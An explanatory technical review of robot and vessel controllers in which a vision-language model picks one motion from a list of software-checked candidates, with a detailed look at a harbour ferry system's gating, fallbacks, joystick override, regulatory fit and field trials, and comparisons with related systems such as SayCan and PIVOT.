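# Foundation models that choose among pre-checked robot trajectories: safety, speed and accuracy

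## What does it mean for a model to choose a robot's motion from a list?

A foundation model is a large model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, that is trained on broad data and reused for many tasks. One way to use such a model in a robot is to have it choose from a list of motions instead of controlling the motors directly. Ordinary robotics software generates a few short motions the robot could make over the next few seconds, checks them and numbers them. The model processes a view of the scene and outputs one of the numbers, or "stop". Other ordinary software then carries out the chosen motion.

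Researchers have built controllers of this kind for sidewalk delivery robots, a small vessel in a harbour and other machines. How much the model's answer determines the machine's motion depends on what the rest of the controller does.

### The layers of a robot controller

Engineers commonly split the job of driving a robot into perception, planning and control. *Proximally Optimal Predictive Control Algorithm for Path Tracking of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) describes the usual version for cars. Perception software turns camera images and other sensor readings into a description of the robot's surroundings. The planner computes a motion toward the goal. The tracking controller then runs the motors, repeatedly comparing the robot's actual position and heading with the planned ones and correcting the difference.

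The planner sends the tracking controller a trajectory. Carlone, in *Trajectory Optimization*, a lecture for an MIT course on autonomous vehicles, distinguishes a trajectory from a path, which is a sequence of points in space without times. A trajectory also specifies when the robot should reach each point, and therefore how fast it must go. A path can include a sharp corner, but no wheeled robot can follow a trajectory that turns it at speed.

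In *Slow Brain, Fast Planner*, Peng, He and colleagues (2026) tested a delivery robot on campus sidewalks. Five times a second, the robot's planner, a neural network, produces 64 trajectories. Each consists of 20 points spaced 0.2 seconds apart and covers the next four seconds. The tracking controller takes the chosen trajectory, aims at a point on it 1 to 1.25 metres ahead (further at higher speed), and computes the forward speed and rate of turn needed to reach that point. It works the same way however the trajectory was chosen, so a designer can change the selection method without changing the controller or anything downstream of it.

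### Why engineers want a foundation model in the loop

The planner on that robot also scores each of its 64 trajectories, and by default the robot follows the one with the highest score. Peng and colleagues found that in difficult places this trajectory may run onto grass, toward a pedestrian or in the wrong direction, even when the set contains a better one. They attribute this to the planner's limited scene understanding. A lawn, for example, is flat and empty, so it looks like a good place to drive if the planner considers only geometry.

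Ships have the same problem, and there it is more dangerous. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a diver-down flag. Sailors know the flag means that people are under the water nearby, but obstacle-detection software treats it as a small object to steer around, if it detects it at all. Similarly, the sensible distance to keep from a burning boat is much larger than the boat's hull. Developers train maritime object detectors on short lists of categories, which tend to leave out rare hazards.

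Vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text, have learned from internet-scale data what many such things mean. But a robot needs motion, not text. One solution is to train the VLM further until it turns images and an instruction directly into robot actions. The result is called a vision-language-action model (VLA). According to *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, a VLA commonly has a vision-language backbone that encodes the scene and the instruction, and an added part, the action head, that maps this encoding to motor commands. Some VLAs write actions as text tokens, one after another, while others output a short sequence of actions all at once, called an action chunk.

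In *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics*, Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues (2025) exclude from their definition of a vision-language-action model (VLA) any model that "merely selects an index" from a set of ready-made skills or control primitives. This rules out SayCan, an early system in which a language model helps choose among named skills, as well as the design described here. They object that a fixed repertoire limits the range of tasks a robot can take on. That is a fair objection to fixed repertoires, but it applies less to a list that a planner rebuilds five times a second.

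General-purpose models can now also produce robot commands without any robot training. Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Agentic Robots* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote movement commands for a robot's hand from camera images and succeeded 22.48% of the time on average across the 42 simulated tasks of the RoboDojo benchmark. The best purpose-trained policy in their comparison succeeded 19.34% of the time. Designers can therefore let a model write its own commands instead of restricting it to a list, though both success rates are still low. Qin and colleagues add that the way a designer connects the model to the robot matters because of slow responses and running costs.

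### One pedestrian, two interfaces

Suppose a robot on a sidewalk comes upon a pedestrian standing directly in its way.

Under free generation, the model produces waypoints or motor commands itself instead of choosing from a list. *UrbanVLA* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a VLA for delivery robots that works this way. It takes camera images and a route, and returns a series of waypoints, each a position and a heading on the ground. This format allows a waypoint that falls on a pedestrian, so the model has to learn to avoid people. Its training includes a reward equal to 0.5 times the progress along the route, minus 1 for a collision and minus 1 for straying too far from the route.

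*WayTrace* (Patel, Frey and colleagues, 2026) also uses a VLM to draw the robot's path, as ten points on the camera image, but doesn't rely on it to avoid obstacles. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the line through these points can pass close to a pole or through a parked bicycle. The line also reflects the scene only as it was when the image was taken. A second, faster network therefore reads depth images five times a second, follows the line roughly and steers around obstacles. With this system, a robot travelled 1.37 km along rural trails and across a campus with two short operator interventions. This shows that freely generated paths can work outdoors if a separate system handles obstacles.

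Peng and colleagues ask much less of the VLM. Their software takes the 18 trajectories with the highest planner scores, draws them on the camera image as coloured lines, and prints a number at the end of each. In the prompt, they tell the VLM that the robot is 0.80 metres wide and that each line shows about four seconds of motion, then ask for the number of one safe line that makes progress toward the goal, or for "stop". In one image from the field tests, a pedestrian was directly ahead. In its reasoning, the VLM wrote that trajectories 9, 18, 42 and 49 led toward the person and that 30 led away and was safe.

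In the design by Christensen and colleagues, the model answers with a whole number from 0 to K, where K is the number of motions on the list and 0 means hold position. With 18 motions there are 19 possible answers, and software can check all of them before querying the model. If the model instead drew a path as ten points on an image, it would have to choose twenty coordinates, and there would be too many possible paths to check. The safety argument for the design rests on that difference. Nonsensical answers are also easier to catch, because software can reject any number outside the range, whereas a bad waypoint looks like any other waypoint.

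### The choice stated formally

Let x be the state, meaning the robot's position, heading and speed together with whatever perception has found nearby. A generator G proposes a finite set of motions G(x). A gate g tests each motion a and returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. With a₀ standing for "stop", the candidate set is

A(x) = { a ∈ G(x) : g(x, a) = 1 } ∪ { a₀ }

and each member of it is a candidate. The selector is whatever returns one member of A(x). It may be a VLM that also sees the camera image, but a learned score or a fixed rule such as "take the straightest" fits the definition equally well. Some designs run the gate after the choice, just before execution, and some run it at both points.

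If every proposal fails the gate, only a₀ remains. The robot also needs a predefined safe behaviour, called the fallback, for when the model times out or returns an unusable answer. The fallback is often the same as a₀. Peng and colleagues allow it to be either a stop or the planner's top choice. Stopping isn't safe for every machine, since a vessel that cuts its engine drifts with the wind and current.

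Two different things can go wrong with the motion that comes out. Suppose J(a) measures how bad a motion is in the current situation. Write â for the candidate the selector picked, a\* for the best-in-set candidate (the one a perfect selector would have picked), and a° for the best motion the robot could have made at all. Then

J(â) − J(a°) = [ J(â) − J(a\*) ] + [ J(a\*) − J(a°) ]

The first bracket is the selector's mistake. The second is a failure of coverage, which occurs when the candidate set contains no motion good enough for the situation. A better VLM can shrink only the first. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the VLM cannot help if the planner offers no good candidate.

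Nobody has J in practice, so experimenters use substitutes. The most common one for ground robots is average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance in metres between the points of the chosen path and the matching points of a reference path, usually one driven by a human operator. ADE is easy to compute but somewhat crude, because if the human passed the pedestrian on the left, an equally good pass on the right gets a bad score.

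The formula also leaves out the delay between when the selector receives A(x) and when it answers. While a VLM takes two seconds to reply, a planner that runs five times a second produces ten candidate sets. By then the pedestrian may have moved, which would make the VLM's choice stale.

### Three things that "valid" can mean

Descriptions of these systems tend to call the trajectories the model chooses from "valid", "feasible" or "safe". These words cover at least three separate properties.

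A motion can be valid in three senses. The first is that the robot can physically follow it. According to *Motion Planning*, a course page from the Swedish university KTH, the motion must obey the system's dynamics, stay within what the motors can deliver, and respect limits such as the friction available between tyres and road. The second is that the motion avoids known obstacles, meaning those that perception has found and, if they move, whose movements someone has predicted. The third is that it suits the situation. Driving across a flower bed or heading for a diver's flag over open water is valid in the first two senses but not the third.

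A gate usually checks for known obstacles. The generator more often ensures that a motion is physically possible, by proposing only motions of a kind the robot can make. Neither normally checks whether a motion is appropriate, because if engineers could write a test for that, they would have little need of a VLM. The harbour vessel's gate, which is typical, requires every visible point of a candidate to lie on water, at least 40 pixels in the image from anything that isn't water, and a straight line toward the flag can meet that requirement.

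Peng and colleagues write in their introduction that the planner has already verified that the candidates are free of collisions, so "any VLM choice is safe by construction". But in their description of the method, the planner is a network trained to favor motions that avoid nearby obstacles, and they describe no separate test that a candidate must pass. Such training makes unsafe candidates rarer but doesn't eliminate them. The prompt seems to be written with this in mind, since the VLM is instructed to reject any trajectory that comes too close to a pedestrian or an obstacle, which would be unnecessary if a check had already removed those trajectories. In the field image with the pedestrian, four of the five trajectories that the VLM discussed led toward the person. Judging by the method, the VLM is doing part of the safety check.

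### Older roots

Robots were choosing from finite lists of simulated motions long before VLMs existed. One standard method for wheeled robots is the Dynamic Window Approach. ROS Wiki's *dwa local planner* describes its implementation in ROS, a widely used collection of open-source robot software. The program samples a set of velocity commands and simulates where each would take the robot over a short period. It discards the ones that would cause a collision and scores the rest on things like distance to obstacles, distance to the goal and speed. The robot executes the command with the best score, then the process repeats. Nav2's documentation page *DWB Controller* lists a descendant of this method as that navigation package's default controller.

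Other researchers prepared the list in advance. A motion primitive is a short piece of movement, such as a gentle left turn. *Funnel Libraries for Real-Time Robust Feedback Motion Planning* (2016) describes a finite library of trajectories, designed offline. Each trajectory has a "funnel", a region that the robot will stay inside as long as disturbances remain within stated bounds. Funnels can change which trajectory looks safest. Suppose a drone in a forest can either roll sharply and miss the trees by a wide margin, or fly straight and miss them narrowly. Flying straight may be safer, because uncertainty may spread the roll's possible outcomes too widely. *Learning Provably Robust Motion Planners Using Funnel Libraries* (2021) added a learned selector. A trained policy scores every primitive, and the robot runs the highest-scoring one in A(x), which here is the set of primitives that can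 safely follow the previous one.

The direct predecessor at sea is a method that Johansen, Perez and Cristofaro published in 2016 in *Ship Collision Avoidance and COLREGS Compliance using Simulation-Based Control Behavior Selection*. It combines 13 changes of course, from 90 degrees to port to 90 degrees to starboard in steps of 15, with four engine commands: keep speed, slow forward, stop and full reverse. That makes 52 behaviours. Every five seconds or so, a simulator predicts where each behaviour would take the ship, and a formula adds up the hazards of collision and running aground, plus any breach of COLREGS, the international rules for avoiding collisions at sea. With the paper's typical settings, halving the predicted distance to another vessel within the safety range multiplies the risk factor by 16. The ship keeps its planned course and speed if the hazard of doing so is low enough,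 and otherwise takes the least hazardous alternative.

Johansen and colleagues used a list to avoid the problems of numerical optimisation, not because they distrusted a model. Optimising over all possible manoeuvres can get stuck on a poor solution or take too long, while simulating the 52 listed manoeuvres always finishes and always finds the best of them. The drawback is that the list covers only some of the possible manoeuvres, so they say designers must craft it with care. Allowing even one change of behaviour partway through would raise the count to 52², or 2,704.

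They also chose not to use a hard gate. Predicted collisions add a penalty to a behaviour's score but never disqualify it, so the ship can still take the least bad option when some collision looks unavoidable, whereas a hard gate would leave only "stop" on the list.

The hazard formula uses positions, velocities and a few properties of each obstacle, such as its type and size, but it can't account for what a flag means. Christensen and colleagues keep the finite list, add their own gate, and replace the formula with a vision-language model (VLM).

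## How does one such system work, from camera image to motion?

Christensen and colleagues call their harbour system Semantic Lookout. On an ordinary trip, a conventional waypoint follower steers the vessel and Semantic Lookout does nothing. After an alert, it picks one cautious manoeuvre, which the vessel carries out until an operator ashore takes the controls or the alert clears.

The interval between alert and takeover matters because the designers expect one operator to eventually supervise many vessels, and that operator will need time to notice the alert, get to the right screen and work out what is happening. In *Takeover Time* (2024), which the designers cite, Shyshova and colleagues report experiments on highly automated inland vessels and expect takeovers to last more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. The test vessel, milliAmpère, is a 5-metre electric ferry prototype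 with a normal speed of 2 knots, so it covers about 20 metres in 20 seconds.

### The alert

A separate detector is meant to raise the alert. Christensen and colleagues adapted it from *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) by Sinha and colleagues. A VLM describes the camera image in one sentence, and a second model turns the sentence into a vector, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. Software then compares the vector with 1,000 stored vectors from ordinary scenes at sea. If the closest match has a cosine similarity below 0.7625, the scene counts as an anomaly.

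In a small test, the detector flagged all ten artificial hazards, such as a burning dock, but also about 4 of 100 ordinary images. That false-alarm rate is high for a detector that runs continuously. It checks one image every second or two, so it would raise a false alarm every 25 to 50 seconds if its errors were independent. They aren't, because consecutive images look alike, but even at a tenth of that rate, someone supervising ten ferries would get a false alarm every 25 to 50 seconds.

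### From pixels to a list

When the alert comes, the software takes a single image from the forward camera. (The vessel also carries radar and lidar, which Semantic Lookout doesn't use.) A small neural network called eWaSR, built for boats, labels every pixel as water or not water. Write W(u) = 1 if pixel u is water and 0 otherwise. From these labels the software computes a clearance map,

D(u) = min ‖u − q‖ over all pixels q with W(q) = 0

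which gives the distance in pixels from u to the nearest thing that isn't water, such as a quay, another hull or a buoy. The software always counts a narrow band along the bottom of the image as water, so that the water in the picture connects to the vessel's own hull.

The software first defines the candidate trajectories in metres. Each one is a straight line from the bow to an endpoint ahead, between a minimum and a maximum distance and within a maximum angle to either side. The software places sample points along each line.

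To check a line against the water labels, the software must work out where it would appear in the image. It uses the standard geometry of a camera. Suppose a sample point lies X metres to the right of the camera's axis, Y metres below it and Z metres ahead. Its pixel coordinates are then

u = f·X/Z + c₁ and v = f·Y/Z + c₂

where f is the focal length expressed in pixels and (c₁, c₂) is the centre of the image. Dividing by Z is what makes distant things look small. Points behind the camera or outside the frame have no pixel and drop out.

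Next comes the gate. A line survives if its endpoint is visible and if every visible sample point satisfies

W(u) = 1 and D(u) ≥ 40

The gate rejects a whole line if any visible point on it is bad. It doesn't check any part of the line between the bow and the bottom edge of the image, because that part is out of view. The band just above that edge always counts as water. The gate could therefore pass a line that starts by running over a swimmer right under the bow.

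In open water hundreds of lines might remain, many of them nearly identical. The software thins them by keeping the line with the most isolated endpoint, then repeatedly adding the line whose endpoint is farthest from all those already kept, until it has 15. It measures these distances in the image, which favours endpoints near the vessel because perspective squeezes distant ones together. Christensen and colleagues describe 15 as a pragmatic number that they did not optimise. Number 0 means station-keeping, in which the thrusters hold the vessel in place against wind and current.

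### What 40 pixels means in metres

By the camera formula, an object X metres to the side of a point at range Z appears f·X/Z pixels away from it, where f is the focal length in pixels. A margin of 40 pixels therefore corresponds to 40·Z/f metres, or 4 centimetres per metre of range if we assume a focal length of 1,000 pixels.

milliAmpère is 2.8 metres wide, and the gate checks a line with no width. If the vessel follows the line perfectly, its hull extends 1.4 metres to each side, and that has to come out of the margin.

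| Range | 40 pixels, sideways | Left over after half the hull's width |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.4 m | −1.0 m |
| 20 m | 0.8 m | −0.6 m |
| 35 m | 1.4 m | 0 m |
| 50 m | 2.0 m | 0.6 m |

With these numbers, the gate lets through a line that clears the corner of a quay 10 metres ahead by 0.4 metres, and a vessel that follows that line hits the quay. A wide-angle lens with a focal length of 500 pixels would double the margins, but they would still be too small at 10 metres.

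The gate is much stricter about obstacles straight ahead. If the camera is 2 metres above the water, water at range Z appears 2,000/Z pixels below the horizon, so an endpoint 10 metres away is 200 pixels below it. A wall behind that endpoint is 40 pixels clear only if it meets the water at most 160 pixels below the horizon, which means it is at least 12.5 metres away. For an endpoint at 20 metres, the wall must be at least 33 metres away. The gate is weakest against obstacles that are close by and slightly to one side.

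Christensen and colleagues call the margin conservative, though they acknowledge that it is most critical at close range and that a production system would use stereo cameras, lidar or radar. At least with this focal length, the margin does not seem conservative in the first 35 metres. The software sets the range Z of each sample point, so it could partly fix this without a new sensor by requiring a clearance of f·m/Z pixels for a margin of m metres. A 3-metre margin would require 300 pixels at a range of 10 metres and 60 at 50 metres.

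### The question and the reply

The software draws the surviving lines on the camera image, with a number at each endpoint, and sends the picture to a VLM. The model gets no map, radar data or distances. The prompt explains what the lines and numbers mean and tells the model to prefer 0 if uncertain.

The model must reply in JSON, a standard text format that software can parse, with a single object containing five fields. Three fields state, in at most 15 words each, what matters in the scene, why it matters for safety, and what the vessel should do in general terms. The other two give the number of the chosen line (`choice_id`) and a confidence between 0 and 1.

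Of the model's outputs, only `choice_id` is used to steer the vessel. The texts go into a log and onto the operator's screen. The published algorithm doesn't check that they match `choice_id`, so the model could recommend passing a buoy on the left and then pick a line that passes it on the right.

In the one live reply that Christensen and colleagues reproduce, the model correctly describes a diver's flag on a buoy to starboard and picks line 11, which runs up the middle of the channel. Its description is about two dozen words long, well over the limit in the published prompt.

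### When something goes wrong

The software sets the choice to 0 and notifies the operations centre ashore if the model takes too long, the connection returns an error, the reply isn't valid JSON, or no line passes the gate.

The handling of numbers outside the range is slightly less clear. According to the text, any reply that breaks the required format leads to station-keeping, but the formula for the choice "clips" the number to the range on offer. Clipping usually means moving a number to the nearest allowed value. On that reading, an answer of 40 would become line 15. That line has passed the gate, but the model didn't choose it, and station-keeping would make more sense.

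In their offline tests, Christensen and colleagues also asked the model three times about the same image and took the majority answer. If all three answers differ, the result is again station-keeping. This rule can discard real agreement, because votes for lines 4, 5 and 6 count as a split even if all three lines lead away from the fire on the same side. On the water, the system makes only one call per alert, so there is no vote.

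All these defaults are the same action, and it isn't always safe. Christensen and colleagues argue that stopping to wait for a human can sometimes increase the risk, which is a large part of their case for having a manoeuvre selector. If the call to the model fails while the vessel is next to a burning boat, the vessel stays there. The VLMs in these tests run in the cloud and the operator steers over a 5G mobile link, so one lost connection could cut off both the model and the operator.

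### From a number to a motion

The vessel can drift or turn while the model is working, so the software converts every line to world coordinates at the moment of the alert, using the vessel's satellite position and heading. Line 11 then stays over the same stretch of water. If the software fixed the lines to the bow instead, a 20-degree swing during the wait would move the end of a 30-metre line by about 10 metres, possibly onto something the gate had ruled out.

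World coordinates don't account for other traffic. If a boat enters the channel after the camera takes the picture, the choice is out of date. The model answers only once per alert, and Semantic Lookout has no step that would revise the choice. The vessel may also have drifted away from the start of the line, and the gate hasn't checked the water it crosses to get back.

A line-of-sight controller steers the vessel by aiming at a point 10 metres further along the line, much as the sidewalk robot's controller aims at a point about a metre ahead. The vessel travels at 1 knot (about half a metre per second), half its normal speed. For choice 0, the software sends the controller only the vessel's current position.

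### Taking over with the joystick

The operator can push the joystick at any time. Let τₘ be the force and turning moment that the automatic controller commands and τₕ what the joystick commands. The thrusters receive

τ = (1 − α)·τₘ + (0.5 + 0.5α)·τₕ

where α is 0 under automatic control and 1 under full manual control. While the operator holds the joystick past a threshold, α climbs from 0 to 1 over a set time T. At the first touch the joystick therefore has half its strength and the automatic controller still has all of its own.

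Christensen and colleagues describe this as guaranteeing at least 50% human authority from the start. Its effect depends on how much thrust the controller commands. If the controller commands full thrust ahead and the operator commands full astern, the sum is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the thrusters keep pushing the vessel forward until α reaches one third. At 1 knot the controller probably needs only a fraction of full thrust. If it commands 0.2 ahead, the sum is −0.3 and the vessel starts braking at once. The override should therefore work immediately in the situation it was built for, but the formula alone doesn't ensure this.

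The designers chose a gradual blend partly so that the vessel returns to automatic control if the signal drops halfway through a takeover. Under the published rule, α also starts to fall some time after the operator lets go of the joystick, so if an operator took over and then released the stick to let the vessel coast, the automatic manoeuvre would gradually resume.

### What the maritime code asks for

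The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, adopted its first safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026. Christensen and colleagues had designed Semantic Lookout around a 2024 draft of the code, and the provisions they relied on remain in the adopted text, which appears in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026).

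The code gives each ship an "operational envelope", a description of what the ship can do and under what conditions. A ship that leaves its envelope should enter a predefined fallback state and notify its crew and remote operators. The actions and procedures for entering and leaving that state should also be predefined and testable. The fallback state must not create an intolerable risk.

A finite list suits these demands fairly well. Before the ship sails, an assessor can examine the rules that generate and check the lines, and run them on thousands of recorded images without a VLM. Every possible motion is short, straight and slow, and has passed the same test. But because the software computes the lines during operation, the assessor would be approving a procedure for making lists, not a specific list.

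It is less clear whether a fallback counts as predefined when a VLM picks it from 16 options at the last moment. Christensen and colleagues argue that the fallback state is predefined and the manoeuvre is one pre-approved action within it. This reading seems reasonable, but a national authority would have to accept it.

The code also requires that the operator be able to override the navigation system. The override should be simple, independent of that system, and able to give the operator control immediately. A joystick is simple, but the software adds its command to the controller's and phases the controller out over time, so it is debatable whether the override is independent and immediate. Under another provision, on transferring operation between control stations and the ship, control "cannot be exercised at multiple locations at the same time". An assessor might object to a phase in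 which the vessel's software and a person ashore steer together.

The IMO does not allow the navigation system to use or modify the voyage plan without approval by the master, the human responsible for the ship. Semantic Lookout adds a short manoeuvre alongside the plan and never edits it, so the route is still available when the operator takes over.

A requirement that is harder for any VLM to meet is that software should have an "explicit and well-defined" operational design domain, the conditions in which it works as intended. Nobody can specify those conditions for a model that learned from internet-scale data, and the designers want to use it specifically in situations that nobody listed in advance. Restricting the output to a list limits the damage from a bad answer, but it doesn't help an assessor predict when one will occur.

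According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026), the code entered into force on 1 July 2026 as a non-mandatory instrument. It covers cargo ships under SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, and IMO invites governments to apply it to autonomous ships under 500 gross tonnage as far as practicable. It does not cover small passenger ferries like milliAmpère. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that IMO expects to set up a working group in December 2026 to plan a phase of gathering experience, to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and to bring it into force in January 2032.

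### Five runs in the harbour

Christensen and colleagues tried the whole chain five times in a sheltered harbour basin, each time with a diver's flag on a blue buoy as the hazard. They positioned the vessel and raised the alert by hand, so the runs don't test the detector. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting, which had done well at recognising diver's flags in their image tests. It took about 30 seconds to answer. The vessel then followed the chosen line until a participant ashore took over with the joystick and brought it to the nearest dock.

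The five participants were all connected to the project. Three had never driven a boat, and none had driven one remotely. The researchers asked them to imagine being the captain in charge of ten ferries and didn't tell them what the anomaly was. All five recognised it to some extent, took over safely and docked without a collision. They agreed that the system was more useful than no guidance.

That is encouraging, but five successes in five runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 45%. The protocol also made the task easier by bringing participants to the control station only after the model had chosen and the vessel had started its manoeuvre. None of them experienced the 30-second wait, so the runs provide little evidence of how an operator would behave during it. An impatient captain might well take the joystick before the model has chosen.

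The interviews afterwards turned up more problems than the runs did. Several participants hadn't understood whether the automatic system was steering or only suggesting, or when it was trying to avoid the flag. They wanted the current mode always displayed, with a clear notice whenever it changed. This confusion is a serious problem in a design that relies on human takeover, and a joystick that temporarily shares control could make it worse.

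Participants also had trouble with the layout. The alert and the model's explanation were on the upper screen and the map was on the lower one, so people who watched the camera view missed the predicted path, and people who watched the map missed what was happening in front of the vessel. They wanted the camera view to show an outline around the hazard with its distance and bearing, the vessel's path and a recommended safe corridor. They also wanted to know when the system had first detected the hazard and whether it was still tracking it. Semantic Lookout analyses only one image, so it was not tracking the hazard.

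Most of them found the model's explanation too long to read while trying to take control of a moving boat. Some coped by ignoring the text.

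## What other ways are there to make the list and to ask for a choice?

The harbour vessel's software draws straight lines, checks them against the water in the picture and has the model return one number. Other systems take their candidates from trained skills, recorded driving or neural networks, and most don't check them before passing them to the selector. Some also have the model return something else, such as a ranking or a probability for every option.

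### A library of skills

In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) built SayCan, a kitchen robot with an arm on a wheeled base. They wrote its list of 551 skills by hand, covering seven families of skills and 17 objects, and used the more reliable ones. Each skill has a short description, such as "pick up the sponge", and a trained policy that moves the robot.

Each skill also has a learned estimate of its chance of success from the robot's current state. The researchers trained this estimate using a reward of 1 for each successful attempt and 0 for each failure.

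This list stays the same wherever the robot is, and being on it means only that someone has trained the skill. When Ahn and colleagues added drawer skills, the language model planned all 21 test requests correctly, but the robot completed only 33% of them because its policies failed when chained together. No separate software checks a skill for collisions before the robot starts.

### Trajectories clustered from human driving

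Planners for self-driving cars often score a fixed list of trajectories, which researchers in that field call a vocabulary. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SparseDriveV2*, name VADv2 and Hydra-MDP as earlier examples. Their own list comes from recordings of human drivers, in four steps:

1. Split each recorded trajectory into a path (points at equal distances along the road) and a speed profile (the average speed in each short time interval).
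2. Run k-means, an algorithm that sorts similar items into groups and represents each group by its average. This gives 1,024 typical paths and, separately, 256 typical speed profiles.
3. Combine every path with every profile, which makes 262,144 trajectories. By time t the car has covered the distance s = Σ vₖ·Δt, so the software places it that far along the path.
4. While driving, let a neural network score paths and speeds separately, keep the best few of each, and score their combinations against the current scene.

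The first three steps happen before the car sets off, so the list is the same on an empty motorway and outside a school. Most entries resemble something a person once drove, but the software clusters paths and speeds separately, so it can pair a hairpin bend with motorway speed. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that such pairs make no sense and rely on the last round of scoring to reject them. That learned score also keeps the car away from other vehicles.

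### Learned anchors

Peng and colleagues' sidewalk robot uses S2E, a planner introduced in *From Seeing to Experiencing* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2025). S2E also starts with k-means, but clusters only the endpoints of recorded trajectories. This produces 64 fixed points called anchors, each representing a rough intention such as "go straight" or "bear left".

At every step, the network combines each anchor with what the camera shows and outputs a path adapted to the scene, a speed and a score. The 64 scores add up to 1. Together they describe where the robot should go next, w, as a mixture of M = 64 bell-shaped distributions:

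q(w) = Σ qₘ · N(w; μₘ, Σₘ)

Here qₘ is the score of anchor m, μₘ is the position its path predicts, and Σₘ is the spread around that position. For each training example, the software finds the anchor h that best matches the recorded motion ŵ and minimises

−log N(ŵ; μₕ, Σₕ) − log qₕ

which pulls that anchor's path toward the recording and raises its score. The other anchors' paths stay where they are. A network with a single path has to compromise between people who passed an obstacle on the left and people who passed it on the right, and the average of the two runs into the obstacle. In simulated scenes with obstacles, He and colleagues measured a success rate of 33% with a single path and 42% with anchors. Going from 1 anchor to 64 also cut the ADE of the best-in-set candidate from 0.21 to 0.09 on a set of off-road recordings. That is a gain in coverage, and it doesn't show that the scores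 pick the right path.

He and colleagues then trained the planner further in simulation, with penalties for collisions. This helped, but the paths it proposes still can't be assumed safe. Driving on its own among simulated obstacles and pedestrians, the planner collided an average of 1.58 times per run. It succeeded in 51% of runs, though a run with two collisions could still count as a success. On a real wheeled robot, it averaged 0.60 collisions per run. He and colleagues attribute the collisions to the lack of 3D perception.

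Peng and colleagues compared ways of cutting the 64 paths down to a list short enough to draw. Keeping the highest-scored paths brought the VLM's choices closest to a human driver's. Spreading the endpoints as far apart as possible, which is how the harbour vessel thins its lines, did about as well. A fixed grid of straight lines, made without the planner, did poorly. Fitting the candidates to the scene seems to help, at least on sidewalks.

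### Paths sampled from lidar

Lidar measures distances with laser pulses, so it gives a robot the shape of the ground and of nearby objects. Song, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *VL-TGS*, feed lidar scans and the robot's recent speeds to a generative network, which compresses them into a vector z. The network turns z into several different vectors,

zₖ = Aₖ·z + bₖ

where Aₖ and bₖ depend on the scan, and decodes each into a path about 10 metres long. Its training rewards paths that stay on drivable ground and differ from one another.

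Song and colleagues acknowledge that the network can't guarantee drivable paths, so their software pools the paths from two consecutive time steps to make it more likely that at least one is good. It then drops near-duplicates, sorts the rest by how close each ends to the goal, and draws them with numbers on the camera image.

Pooling improves coverage but can also add bad paths. The generator also often misses people, whom the VLM is supposed to detect. A Dynamic Window-type planner then follows the selected path and steers around obstacles, so the collision check applies to the robot's actual motion rather than to the list. This protects the robot from a bad candidate, but the robot may leave the path the VLM picked.

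### Multiplying likelihood by the chance of success

SayCan doesn't ask its language model to write an answer. A language model assigns a probability to any continuation of a text, so software can read off how likely the model would be to continue a request with each skill's description. It multiplies that by the skill's estimated chance of success:

score(π) = p(ℓ | i) · p(c | s, ℓ)

where π is the skill, ℓ its description, i the person's instruction, s the current state and c the event that the skill succeeds. The product follows from a simple assumption. A skill that fails makes no progress on the request, and a skill that succeeds makes progress with the probability that the language model gives it.

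Suppose someone has spilled a drink and there is no sponge in view. With made-up numbers, the scores might be:

| Skill | Language model | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Go to the table | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.143 |

If the robot relied on the language model alone, it would try to pick up a sponge before finding one. Choosing the skill with the highest product of scores makes it find a sponge first. The software then adds "find a sponge" to the text and scores every skill again, repeating the process until "done" scores highest.

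Ahn and colleagues tested this method on 101 instructions. It chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% of them, compared with 67% without the success estimates, and the robot completed 74% of the instructions. When they instead let the language model write its plan freely and matched each step to the most similar skill, 74% of the plans were correct. Scoring a list without the success estimates was therefore no better than free writing, and the gain came from the estimates.

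A low estimated chance of success doesn't rule out a skill, because the score multiplies that estimate by the language model's probability. A skill with a language-model probability of 0.9 and a 5% chance of success scores 0.045, higher than the 0.040 for a skill with a probability of 0.05 and an 80% chance of success.

SayCan's language model also gets no feedback on what happened, so a failed grasp can affect the next choice only through the success estimates. More recent systems provide this feedback. Qin and colleagues describe "agentic" robots in which a foundation model coordinates trained skills, including whole VLAs, and revises its plan after new observations. After the robot pulls on a drawer, for example, the model can check a new image to decide whether the robot should reach inside or pull again.

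### Numbers drawn on the picture

Skills can be listed by name, but the difference between two curves across a sidewalk is hard to put into words. In *PIVOT*, Nasiriany, Xia and colleagues (2024) drew the options on the camera image as numbered arrows and asked a VLM to pick the best ones. In their tests, this worked much better than asking the VLM to choose between words such as "left" and "up". The sidewalk robot and the harbour vessel use the same kind of picture.

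PIVOT has no planner behind it. It starts with random arrows and improves them over several rounds:

1. Sample a set of actions from a probability distribution (about 10 worked best).
2. Draw them on the image with numbers.
3. Ask the VLM which few are most promising.
4. Fit a new bell-shaped distribution to those few, and return to step 1.

After a fixed number of rounds, the robot executes one of the VLM's picks. Nasiriany and colleagues also ran this process three times in parallel and combined the answers.

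In four navigation tasks with a real robot, the success rate averaged 38% with one round and 50% with three. With three parallel copies, it averaged 81% with one round each and 75% with three. The published rates for individual tasks are all multiples of 25%, which suggests about four attempts per task, so the difference between 81% and 75% may be a single run. Nasiriany and colleagues found that combining parallel copies with repeated rounds worked best in offline tests, but on the real robot, running parallel copies seems to have helped more than refining the arrows over several rounds.

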